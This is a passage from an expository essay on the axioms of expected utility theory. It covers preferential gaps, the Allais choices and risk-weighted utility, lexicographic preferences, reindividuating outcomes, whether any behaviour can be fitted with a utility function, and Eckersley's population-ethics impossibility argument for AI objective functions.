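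Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument starts from the reasons behind the missing preference. In their version, the outcomes are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Each gamble offers the same chance of each career, so the considerations of fulfilment balance out, leaving the extra dollar as a reason to prefer the second gamble. They also derive this verdict from transitivity, together with a relative of the independence axiom and the assumption that only probabilities matter when a choice involves no incomparable outcomes. They claim only that people with preferential gaps can't use this puzzle as an excuse for ignoring the dollar, not that such gaps are rational.

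The watch is more troublesome. Both functions value a coin toss between the egg and the album at 5 and the watch at 4.5, so Clara prefers the toss to the watch. But she prefers neither prize to the watch, because the second function ranks the watch above the egg and the first ranks it above the album. She therefore breaks a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, that nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The principle is hardly controversial when preferences are complete. Lederman proves that when there are preference gaps among a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given some other plausible assumptions. He also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

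Francis and Gustafsson would rather give up Negative Dominance. They imagine an applicant choosing between a job that offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and an even gamble between two other jobs, one offering $100,000 with 55 days and the other $200,000 with 5 days. On average the gamble gives $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both, so someone who values money and days at constant rates should turn it down. She can reasonably do so even if she can't say whether the first job is better than either of the other two.

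Tarsney and colleagues draw a different conclusion, about what is better overall and not only about one person's preferences. Suppose a coin will decide the careers of two people. In the first lottery, it decides which of them becomes an artist and which a banker. In the second, heads makes both artists, with slightly improved lives, and tails makes both bankers. Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is better in the second, so the second seems better for everyone. But if the two careers are incomparable, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery isn't better. Tarsney and colleagues blame the assumption that the careers are incomparable. They admit, however, that people who believe in incomparability could naturally reject Negative Dominance instead. The job offer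 example gives those people a reason to reject it other than saving their own view.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Transitivity has fewer critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a buyer who judges the first two cars by speed, the second and third by safety, and the first and third by beauty, because a different feature stands out in each comparison. Her preferences can form a cycle, which transitivity rules out. The same can happen to a buyer with a fixed rule, such as preferring whichever car is better in at least two of the three respects. Her preferences form a cycle if the first car beats the second on speed and safety, the second beats the third on speed and beauty, and the third beats the first on safety and beauty.

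Even this buyer's preferences have a representation of a kind. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) reports that in 2019 Kazuhiro Hara and colleagues found a representation for preferences that satisfy independence but need not be complete or transitive. It uses a collection of sets of functions, and one lottery is at least as preferred as another when every function in at least one of the sets ranks it at least as high. For the car buyer, there are three sets, one for each pair of features.

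Her preferences are hard to call reasonable, though, because if all three cars are for sale, she prefers another car to whichever one she buys. Broome objects that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what we compare it with. Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, which Thoma also discusses, is a better case for intransitivity. A person wears a device that delivers an electric current, and each week she can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. She can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so every step looks worth taking, but the highest settings are excruciating and she would much rather be back at zero. A defender of transitivity has to say that some step makes her worse off even though she can't feel the difference.

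### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known challenge to independence in the early 1950s. Suppose a person faces two separate choices about a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
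| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. A makes them millionaires for certain, and they don't want to risk that for a 10% chance of five million. In the second choice they will probably get nothing either way, so they accept a 10% chance of winning instead of 11% for the bigger prize.

No utility function produces both choices. If a person prefers A to B, then

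u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.89 · u($1m) + 0.01 · u($0),

and when we subtract 0.89 · u($1m) from both sides we get

0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0).

If she prefers D to C, then

0.10 · u($5m) + 0.90 · u($0) > 0.11 · u($1m) + 0.89 · u($0),

and when we subtract 0.89 · u($0) we get

0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0) > 0.11 · u($1m).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, even if the second, third and fourth millions matter less to her than the first, which is how expected utility theory usually explains caution about money.

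A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so independence requires anyone who chooses A over B to choose C over D. The statistician Leonard Savage made the Allais choices when he first met a problem of this kind. He then set it out as a table of tickets, decided he had made a mistake, and changed his second choice.

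Should everyone follow him? His argument assumes that what happens on the covered tickets cannot bear on what is worth risking on the others. A person who makes the Allais choices can reply that she is choosing a whole lottery, and that a lottery has features which none of its branches has, such as a guaranteed minimum. The minimum is a million dollars in A and nothing in B, C and D. We can see this only if we look at all three columns together. (One could also redescribe the $0 in B as "nothing, when a million was certain", but then it is no longer the same outcome as the $0 in D.)

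Lara Buchak has developed this reply into a theory. An agent has numbers u for outcomes, as before, but she also has a risk function r, which determines how much weight she gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Order the outcomes of a lottery from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let p₂ be the probability of getting x₂ or something better, p₃ the probability of getting x₃ or something better, and so on. The risk-weighted expected utility of the lottery is

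REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

We start with the utility of the lottery's worst outcome and add each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r goes from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%, so the agent gives more weight to the worse outcomes than an expected utility maximizer does.

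Suppose r(p) = p², and let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Then

- REU(A) = 1
- REU(B) = 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- REU(C) = 0.11² · 1 = 0.0121
- REU(D) = 0.10² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 = 0.02

So she chooses A and D. With the same numbers and r(p) = p, the values of A, B, C and D are 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, and she would choose B and D. With the original risk function and the first two utilities fixed at 0 and 1, she chooses A and D whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99.

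Buchak therefore replaces the single function with a pair, u and r. Here u is not a utility function in the theorem's sense, because its expected value doesn't rank lotteries as the agent does. As Tarsney and colleagues note, the theory still satisfies stochastic dominance, the rule that one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level. The agent may trade the size of her gains against their security, but she may not turn down a lottery that is better in this sense.

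Buchak's opponents can still press Savage's point. Once the agent learns that the winning ticket is not among 12 to 100, both choices become the same one, between a million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. It may seem superstitious to let the prize on those tickets affect her preference when she knows she won't get it. Buchak's agent answers that she had to choose before the draw, when she could still guarantee herself at least a million. The two sides disagree about whether every reason for choosing a lottery must come from one of its branches. Appealing to independence can't settle this, because anyone who accepts the axiom has already accepted that every reason must.

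### Lives first, money second

Continuity fails when one kind of good takes absolute priority over another. Suppose Grace runs a relief charity. She compares two plans by the expected number of lives they save, and considers the expected money left over only if those numbers are exactly equal. Her preferences are lexicographic (dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match), and continuity is the only axiom they break.

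Grace prefers saving one life and having no money left (a) to saving nobody and having a dollar left (b), and she prefers b to saving nobody and having nothing left (c). Continuity requires some gamble between a and c that is exactly as good as b. No such gamble exists, because a zero chance of a is just c, which is worse than b, and any chance above zero saves more lives on average than b does, so it is better.

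No real-valued utility function can represent this jump once gambles are included. Set u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 1. Since Grace prefers b to c, u(b) must be some positive number, however small. But a gamble that saves the life with probability u(b)/2 has an expected utility of u(b)/2, which is less than u(b), although Grace prefers the gamble to b. A single function can still rank sure outcomes. For sums up to a million dollars, for instance, we could count each life as 1 and each dollar as one two-millionth. This ranks every sure outcome as Grace does, but its expected utility is higher for a dollar than for a one-in-ten-million chance of saving a life.

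Clara's remedy doesn't work for Grace either. Every function in the set would have to rank even the tiniest chance of a at least as high as b, and as that chance shrinks toward zero, this forces u(b) to equal u(c). The unanimity rule would then make Grace indifferent between b and c, which she isn't. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, reports a related impossibility for lexicographic preferences when the functions have to be continuous.

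In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, we can represent them by giving each outcome an ordered list of utilities instead of a single number. To compare two lotteries, we take the expected value of each entry and compare the first entries, going on to the next only if those are equal. For Grace, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life gets (0.001, 0) and a million dollars gets (0, 1,000,000), so she prefers the chance of saving a life. With finitely many outcomes, the lists are finite.

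Many people believe they have preferences like Grace's about their own lives, and say they wouldn't accept any chance of death in exchange for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at a small risk of being killed by a car. Every drive and flight is a similar gamble. This is good evidence that most people who claim to put life before money don't do so when the risk is small enough. But it doesn't show that always putting life first would be unreasonable, since a person might decide, on reflection, that she ought to stay on her side of the street.

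Grace would find this policy very hard to live by. Almost any two plans differ at least slightly in the number of lives they can be expected to save, so her second entry would hardly ever affect her choice. She would spend the charity's last million to raise somebody's chance of survival by one in a trillion. She would behave almost exactly like someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved, and that person has a utility function.

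Grace might let money affect her choices by ignoring any chance of saving a life if that chance is below one in a million. But then she also breaks independence. She prefers saving a life for certain to getting a dollar for certain. If we reduce each to a one in ten million chance, with nothing happening otherwise, she ignores the chance of saving a life and prefers the chance of a dollar.

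## The case that a utility function always exists and so says little

Suppose we advise Ben and Clara to maximize expected utility. Clara can't do this, because she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, so no single function ranks lotteries as she does. Ben does it automatically, because his preferences satisfy the axioms and we chose his utilities so that whatever he prefers has the higher expected value. The philosopher James Dreier concludes in *Rational preference* (1996) that it is misleading to think of decision theory as telling people to maximize their expected utility.

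The advice suggests that utility is like money, something we can count without asking what a person prefers and then try to get more of. But in the theorem, the numbers come from the preferences, so Dreier replaces the advice with "Attend to the Axioms!" He still hopes, especially on behalf of Humeans, that decision theory can account for much of practical rationality. Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that people go wrong only when their preferences don't fit together. If they are right, much of practical rationality depends on the axioms.

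Ben could still use the old advice. If he prefers the coffee but takes the gamble because his friends are watching, he can use the advice as a reminder to choose what he prefers. If someone offers him a lottery with thirty prizes, he may have no preference about it until he has calculated its expected utility. Dreier can accept both cases, because Ben is only bringing a choice or a new preference into line with the preferences he already had. The argument is weaker against the people Thoma calls realists. If utility measures how strongly Ben desires each drink, his preferences could satisfy every axiom and still fail to maximize the expected strength of his desires, so the advice would add something to the axioms.

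Under Dreier's argument, the axioms still rule something out, since Clara breaks one of them. The charge of emptiness is the stronger claim that we can always choose what counts as an outcome so that nobody breaks an axiom, and that anything that acts therefore has a utility function.

### A robot that only twitches

Imagine a robot that twitches once a second. It could also stay still or plug itself into the wall, but it never does. Its history at any moment is the full sequence of what it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule that fixes its next action after every possible history. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe that turns any policy into a utility function:

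U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten seconds, the robot scores 10 by twitching every second, and it would score 9 if it stayed still once. Constant twitching scores higher than any other sequence of actions, so the robot is maximizing its utility. Others had made the same observation before Shah, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes.

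The recipe needs a correction if the robot's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose its battery dies after five seconds, or after ten if it spends one of the first five plugging itself in. The robot's policy is to twitch every second, so it scores 5 and stops. If it twitched four times, plugged itself in and twitched five more times, it would score 9. Plugging in therefore has higher utility, even though the robot never does it. We can fix this by giving the robot no more points once it departs from its policy. Plugging in at the fifth second then leaves it with 4 points instead of 5. This works for any policy, even when chance affects what the robot observes, because a robot that has followed its policy so far gets at least one more point by following it again and no more points if it departs.

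The two functions describe different robots. With the uncorrected function, utility is the number of twitches, so a robot that maximized it would protect its battery and perhaps do much else to keep twitching. The corrected function fits a robot whose motor runs on a timer until the power fails.

In 2011 Daniel Dewey used a simpler function that assigns numbers only to complete histories. A history gets 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. Dewey would have liked to show that all agents that maximize a utility function over their histories share some behavior, but he explained that this was impossible because every agent maximizes such a function. If some computer program could produce the agent's behavior, we can also compute its utility function by running the program on each part of a history and checking whether the actions match.

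A function with only two values can still satisfy the axioms. As with Dot's drinks, any assignment of numbers works, and lotteries over histories can have any expected value between 0 and 1.

A better complaint is that we can't write the function down until we know what the robot does. Critics compare this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes. If we built a machine to maximize the function, it could run the robot's original program to find the next action, label that action with a 1, and then choose the action with the label. The last two steps don't change what the machine does. Defenders reply that these steps make it a utility maximizer. They are right by the definition, but we have learned nothing about the robot that we couldn't already learn from its program.

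We also haven't measured anything. Ben's 0.6 for coffee came from his attitude to lotteries, and under the theorem we could change only the scale. For the robot, we can give 1 to every history in which it keeps to its policy and any numbers below 1 to the others, and its behavior will still be optimal. We therefore can't learn from its behavior whether one missed twitch is better than ten. Three of the four axioms mainly constrain choices between lotteries, and we never watched the robot choose between lotteries over whole histories. If we offered it such a choice, its response would become part of a longer history, and we could write a new function to fit that.

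The recipe therefore fits any behavior, but not every set of preferences. Clara has to take either the egg or the album, and the recipe assigns a 1 to whichever she takes. The resulting description omits her judgment that neither is better. This may not matter to someone who identifies preferences with dispositions to choose, but for someone who takes preferences to be judgments, the description leaves out what the axioms were about.

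### Four outcomes from three fruits

Treating a whole history as an outcome is an extreme version of an older move that philosophers call reindividuation, which means counting what looked like one outcome as two or more. Suppose Felix takes an apple over an orange, an orange over a banana, and a banana over an apple. We can't fit these choices by giving each fruit one number, but we can fit them with four numbers if we count getting an apple after refusing a banana as a different outcome from getting an apple after refusing an orange.

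| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| An apple after refusing an orange | 3 |
| An orange | 2 |
| A banana | 1 |
| An apple after refusing a banana | 0 |

Felix now takes the option with the higher utility each time. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that we can remove any cycle this way. If so, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences.

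Some divisions of this kind are sensible, though. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes one of two fruits and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered a big apple and a small one, she takes the small one, because she cares that leaving it for her host would be rude. Her choices form a cycle if we list only the fruit she takes. Once we also list what she leaves, we can give 3 to the big apple when she leaves an orange, 2 to the orange, 1 to the small apple, and 0 to the big apple when she leaves the small one. These are the same numbers we gave Felix, so we can't tell from them that she has a reason and he may have none.

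Regret does for the Allais choices what politeness does for the guest's. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and she may feel much worse about it than she would about drawing a blank in D. If we make "nothing, with regret" a separate outcome and give it a low enough utility, A comes out above B while D stays above C. (With the utilities of 0, 1 and 2 from the example of Buchak's theory, regret has to be below −9.)

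A person who prefers A to B for this reason must also, whatever her utilities are, turn down a ten-in-eleven chance of five million when she could have one million for certain, provided that losing would bring the same regret. If she accepts that gamble, regret of a fixed size doesn't explain her choices. We could then say that her regret varies from one gamble to the next, but each such adjustment leaves fewer choices that could contradict the explanation.

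### Rewriting duties as values

Moral philosophers have the same argument about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Many people think it wrong to kill one person even to prevent five other killings. A consequentialist who counts every killing as equally bad has to disagree. But suppose each person has her own ranking of outcomes, in which a killing she commits is worse than any number committed by others. If she refuses to kill, she brings about the best outcome by her own ranking. Some people would add that she may not kill one person today even to stop herself from killing five next week. Her ranking can include this too, if it treats a killing she commits now as worse than all those she would commit later.

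Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory. Dreier suggested in 1993 that we can do it to moral theories quite generally, as long as different agents may have different rankings. Douglas Portmore defends the practice because it keeps the attractive idea that bringing about the best available outcome is never wrong, but avoids the verdicts that put people off consequentialism. If it worked for every theory, though, everyone with a moral view would be a consequentialist, and calling someone one would no longer mean much.

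Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some moral theories cannot be restated as consequentialist ones. One example is a theory that allows moral dilemmas, in which whatever a person does is wrong. If she has finitely many options, at least one has an outcome that no other outcome beats, and a theory that tells her to maximize must permit that option. Brown also requires a consequentialist theory to rank outcomes the same way for everyone, so it cannot have each person rank her own killings as worse than other people's. Portmore and Brown can agree about which acts each theory forbids and still disagree about whether consequentialism is empty, because they set different limits on what can count as value.

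Even a successful translation may change a theory's reasons. A person may refuse to kill because the victim has a right to live, without any thought of which outcome ranks higher. The rewritten theory gives the same verdict but explains it by the ranking. Two theories can therefore agree about every act and still give different reasons why an act is wrong, just as a utility function can match Felix's choices without explaining them.

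### Which differences count

John Broome thinks we can allow the guest's distinction and still refuse Felix's. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured. If we distinguish a cowardly stay at home from an ordinary one, his preferences no longer form a cycle. He ranks the ordinary stay at home first, then Rome, then the mountains, then the cowardly stay.

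Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can make staying at home worse, so Maurice may draw his distinction. But Felix's preferences still form a cycle, because having refused a banana doesn't make an apple worse. Broome also offers a version that lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no reason to prefer one. Felix violates this version too, since he isn't indifferent between his two apples.

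Under this rule, transitivity forbids some patterns of preference. But a Humean can't accept the rule, because applying it to Felix means telling him that a particular preference is irrational by itself, however well it fits with the rest. Broome intends this conclusion. He argues that anyone who wants practical rationality to be only consistency must either start judging particular preferences or allow people to choose in any pattern.

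Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, describes a further difficulty with Broome's rule. We wanted decision theory to help us judge whether preferences are rational, but we can't apply the rule until we know which preferences could be rational. We can escape this circle by drawing on ethics or common sense. The theory then does forbid some patterns of preference, but only with the help of judgments that the axioms don't contain.

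Filipović doubts that anyone could make these judgments in a principled way. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having just refused to climb one. If that feeling makes staying home a different outcome, it is hard to deny that feelings also change the outcomes for Herb, an investor in Filipović's paper whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. To count Maurice's feeling but not Herb's, we would need a list of the feelings that people may rationally take into account. If we say instead that silliness doesn't count, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore a feeling he will have.

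Bermúdez considers a rule that needs no such list, an invariance principle on which two descriptions of the same facts can't be two different outcomes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 of them for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, yet when the same options are described as deaths, most prefer the gamble to losing 400 for certain. We can see that "200 saved" and "400 lost" are the same result without any theory of what is worth wanting. But the principle doesn't help with Felix or Herb, because refusing a banana and refusing an orange are different events. And if outcomes are whole histories, they include the words people heard, so some utility function fits even the reversal in the experiment.

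Dreier looked for a test that would save the Humean without judging what people want. If Maurice really distinguishes two ways of staying at home, transitivity requires him to prefer the non-cowardly one to mountaineering. Nobody can give him that choice, since staying at home is cowardly whenever he could be climbing instead. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer it to mountaineering. If he wouldn't, or if he never cared about cowardice, his preferences are irrational after all.

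Mamou objects that the test can fail people whose choices make sense. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even better than skiing. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She would rather go skiing than stay at home even when cowardice isn't at issue, so she fails the test if we ask her the question we put to Maurice. Dreier can answer that Mauricette distinguishes two visits to Rome, so we should instead ask whether she prefers Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates such a reply and complains that people would have to check a great many imaginary preferences before they could call themselves rational.

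Herb is a more serious problem for Dreier because he can pass Dreier's test. He ranks "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". Filipović argues that anyone with a cycle could add suitable imaginary preferences in the same way. A person who hasn't thought about her cycle, or doesn't care what she turned down, can still fail the test. But no pattern of actual choices is enough to fail it, and an economist who defines preferences by choices has nothing to apply it to.

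Philip Pettit starts from the properties that a person cares about. Suppose John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. He wants to go because he would see the film, and is reluctant because he would disappoint her. Pettit argues that properties like these motivate people, and that decision theory must draw on everyday psychology to decide which outcomes are the same. We then only have to find out whether John cares about his mother's feelings, and can avoid Broome's question of whether he ought to.

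Evidence from other choices can help with that. If Maurice dislikes cowardice, we would also expect him to choose the mountains over a quiet weekend at his cousin's house. Felix's dislike of apples after bananas doesn't help us predict what he will do when offered a pear. But Pettit's approach doesn't exclude Herb if he sincerely cares which shares are side by side. Mamou's own proposal has the same weakness. It requires us to include everything relevant to the agent in the description of the outcomes before we apply the axioms, so that nobody can rescue a cycle afterwards by adding a convenient detail. But Herb could have told us at the start that the alternatives matter to him.

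Filipović concludes that rules that defer to the agent permit too much, while rules that overrule the agent need a separate theory of what is worth caring about. He suggests that we stop dividing outcomes and accept that transitivity isn't a universal requirement. We could then insist on it when Herb invests for profit but not when Maurice plans a holiday. This keeps the axiom strong where it applies, but somebody still has to judge which kinds of choice it applies to.

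### Functions over money or states of the world

Some defenders of coherence arguments, which hold that agents who break the axioms do worse by their own lights, reply that they never had functions on histories in mind. They were thinking of resources, or of the state of the world at one time. Suppose Felix has a banana and three cents, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit he prefers. He swaps the banana for an orange, the orange for an apple, and the apple for a banana. A utility function that depends only on his fruit and his money would have to satisfy

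u(banana, 3¢) < u(orange, 2¢) < u(apple, 1¢) < u(banana, 0¢).

So Felix would have to prefer a banana on its own to a banana with three cents. If we assume that he always wants more money, no such function exists, and the theory does rule something out. But this result depends on that assumption. If Felix enjoys trading enough to pay three cents for it, a function on histories fits him, and he may have no reason to regret the trades.

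In a classroom stock market with pretend money, some pupils might only want to make the prices show funny numbers. The others could take their money again and again. Measured in pretend money, these pupils' results would be terrible, but they might be getting exactly what they want. They would soon run out of money, and the pupils who care about it would then set the prices. This explains why a market may come to look coherent, but it gives the pupils who wanted funny numbers no reason to start caring about pretend money.

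Shah accepts that coherence theorems have real consequences once we add assumptions about resources and what the agent wants from them. He was objecting to the more abstract argument that coherence alone implies that advanced AI systems would pursue goals. The defenders accept that the theorems imply little when the outcomes are whole histories. The two sides still disagree about how often the extra assumptions are safe. For a bacterium that needs food, or a firm that needs cash, it is usually obvious which resources are limited, and the theorems can then yield predictions that could turn out to be false. If we know only that an agent is intelligent, we don't know which resources are limited for it.

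Restricting the function to states of the world, rather than histories, is only a partial safeguard. It can leave out things that matter, such as whether somebody bought a house or got it by fraud, if no trace of the difference survives. If traces do survive, the earlier construction still works. Suppose the twitching robot keeps a reliable log of its actions. A complete description of the world at the end of the day includes the log, so we can give 1 to every state in which the log matches the robot's policy and 0 to every other state. To rule this out, we have to describe states coarsely enough to omit the log and any other record of how the robot behaved.

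## The case that no utility function meets our moral and design demands

Any utility function that fits the twitching robot's behavior will do, because nobody relies on the robot. But software that divides a health service's budget affects who lives, how well they live and who is born, so its utility function must also rank outcomes in a way that people can accept. Someone who makes the fourth denial grants that many utility functions exist but says that none meets this requirement.

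Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not use objective functions "in the strict mathematical sense". Such systems include autonomous weapons, tools that assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and systems that allocate medical care. Eckersley extends the conclusion to bureaucracies with rigid rules. The argument is about sure outcomes, so "utility function" here means any set of numbers that ranks outcomes. The argument also applies to von Neumann and Morgenstern's functions, because a function that ranks lotteries also ranks sure outcomes.

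### Four conditions and a cycle

The argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that if we always prefer more total welfare, we have to accept that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius, another philosopher, has proved several theorems showing that we can avoid this conclusion only by giving up something else that seems hard to deny. The simplest theorem Eckersley uses has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal.

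- *Quality.* There is a population of equally well-off people with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Inequality Aversion.* Take any group at a high level of welfare, and choose a middle level and a low level. If enough other people are at the low level, it is at least as good for everybody to be at the middle level instead.
- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
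- *Dominance Addition.* If we make all the existing people better off and add people whose lives are worth living, we do not make things worse.

Thomas (2016) gives a three-step proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Suppose a life at welfare level 100 is excellent, and lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. Quality guarantees that some population A is at least as good as any population at these low levels. Suppose A has a million people at level 100.

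Now raise everyone in A to 101 and add 99 million people at 1. Call the result A+. By Dominance Addition it is not worse than A, which in a complete ranking means that it is at least as good. Next, put all 100 million people at 2 and call this B. The total welfare is the same as in A+, 200 million, but everyone has an equal share. If 99 million extra people are enough for Inequality Aversion, B is at least as good as A+. (If they aren't, we can add more.) Finally, raise everybody to 3 and call this Z, which is better than B by Egalitarian Dominance. Writing ≻ for "better than" and ≽ for "at least as good as", we have

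Z ≻ B ≽ A+ ≽ A.

Z is better than A by transitivity. But Quality requires A to be at least as good as Z, so a ranking that met all four conditions would have to rank Z above itself.

Eckersley doubts that machine learning can solve the problem. If people endorse each step when asked about one pair of outcomes at a time, a system that turns their answers into a single ranking has to contradict some of them. Conflicting values are also hard to combine. Suppose we score a population by its total welfare plus 8 billion times its average welfare. With 8 billion people the two parts are equal, but with 800 billion the average contributes only about 1% of the score, so the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by total welfare.

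### Leaving comparisons undecided

Eckersley proposes letting the ranking have gaps. A ranking with gaps can't satisfy all four conditions either. If A is at least as good as Z, then A is better than B and therefore better than A+, which Dominance Addition forbids. But a partial ranking can leave the comparison undecided instead of violating a condition outright, as a complete ranking must.

Eckersley proves that a partial order escapes a cycle of this kind only if it leaves at least two of the comparisons undecided. Suppose it left only the comparison of A with Z undecided. The other three would together imply that Z is better than A, so the ranking would decide the comparison after all, and contradict Quality. The same thing happens whichever single comparison we leave undecided, because the other three always form a chain between its two options.

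Two gaps can be enough for this cycle, as we can see by using two functions and the unanimity rule, as we did for Clara. Let one function be total welfare. Let the other count only how far each life is above or below a welfare of 10, so that a life at 1 counts as −9. This resembles Broome's view that it is vague how good a life must be before adding it improves the world, which Eckersley mentions as a plausible example. In millions, the scores are:

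| Population | Total welfare | Welfare relative to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million at 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A+: 1 million at 101, 99 million at 1 | 200 | −800 |
| B: 100 million at 2 | 200 | −800 |
| Z: 100 million at 3 | 300 | −700 |

Both functions put Z above B and make B and A+ equally good. They disagree about A and A+ and about A and Z, so those comparisons stay open. (As Dominance Addition is worded, the gap between A and A+ even satisfies it, since A+ is not worse. Only Quality is then left undecided.)

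Gaps of this kind can affect more comparisons than we might want. Suppose we halve the welfare of the million people in A, from 100 to 50, and add 99 million people at 5. Total welfare rises from 100 million to 545 million, while the other score falls from 90 million to −455 million, so the system ranks neither outcome above the other. But if adding people at 5 is neither good nor bad, we would expect the harm to the original million to make the new outcome worse. Broome calls incomparability "greedy" when it prevents other values from deciding the ranking in this way.

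The gaps also have to be in believable places. Parfit suggested late in life that B and A+ may be only imprecisely comparable, because B is better in total welfare or equality but the best things in people's lives are worse. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that a life barely worth living could contain the best things, if sixty splendid years were followed by twenty of horrible suffering. He also breaks the change from A+ to B into many small ones. In each, one of the best-off people loses a little, and a possibly large number of the worst-off each gain at least as much. It is hard to see why we couldn't compare the outcomes of such a change, and if each change is an improvement, so is the whole series.

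A system with gaps in its preferences still needs some way to respond when it reaches one. Eckersley lists options including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a human supervisor, and admits that none is ideal. When patients are waiting for treatment, doing nothing means choosing to leave them untreated.

As an alternative to gaps, Eckersley considers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons in the cycle, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n comparisons, the bound is 1/n. Suppose the system gives equal probability to four rankings, each of which breaks the cycle at a different point. Then each of the four comparisons is 75% likely to be right. If the system always chooses the outcome more likely to be better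 from each pair, it will go around the cycle. If it is offered all four outcomes at once, each is equally likely to be best, and under one of Eckersley's rules it would ask for supervision. It could instead attach a utility function to each ranking, put these functions on a common scale and average them, as Clara could if she were merely unsure of her tastes, but it would then have a single utility function again.

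### Giving up a condition

The obvious reply to Eckersley is that if four conditions contradict each other, we should reject one of them. Complete rankings are then easy to find. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, gives examples of such rankings for a related theorem with five conditions, and four of those examples also work here.

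- Ranking by total welfare violates only Quality.
- Ranking by the welfare of the best-off person violates only Inequality Aversion.
- Ranking by welfare relative to a positive critical level, such as the 10 in the table, violates only Dominance Addition.
- Treating all populations as equally good violates only Egalitarian Dominance.

Each of these rankings assigns a number to every population, and if we rank lotteries by the expected value of those numbers, the resulting preferences satisfy all four VNM axioms. Eckersley's cycle therefore limits which utility functions we can accept if we want to keep some of the conditions, but it doesn't show that a moral agent can't be coherent. The conflict doesn't depend on completeness either, since Arrhenius's five-condition theorem assumes only that "at least as good as" is transitive and that every population is at least as good as itself.

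Many philosophers and economists would drop Quality. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), twenty-nine authors agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Some think the conclusion is true, and others are unsure but don't think it should decide whether a theory is adequate.

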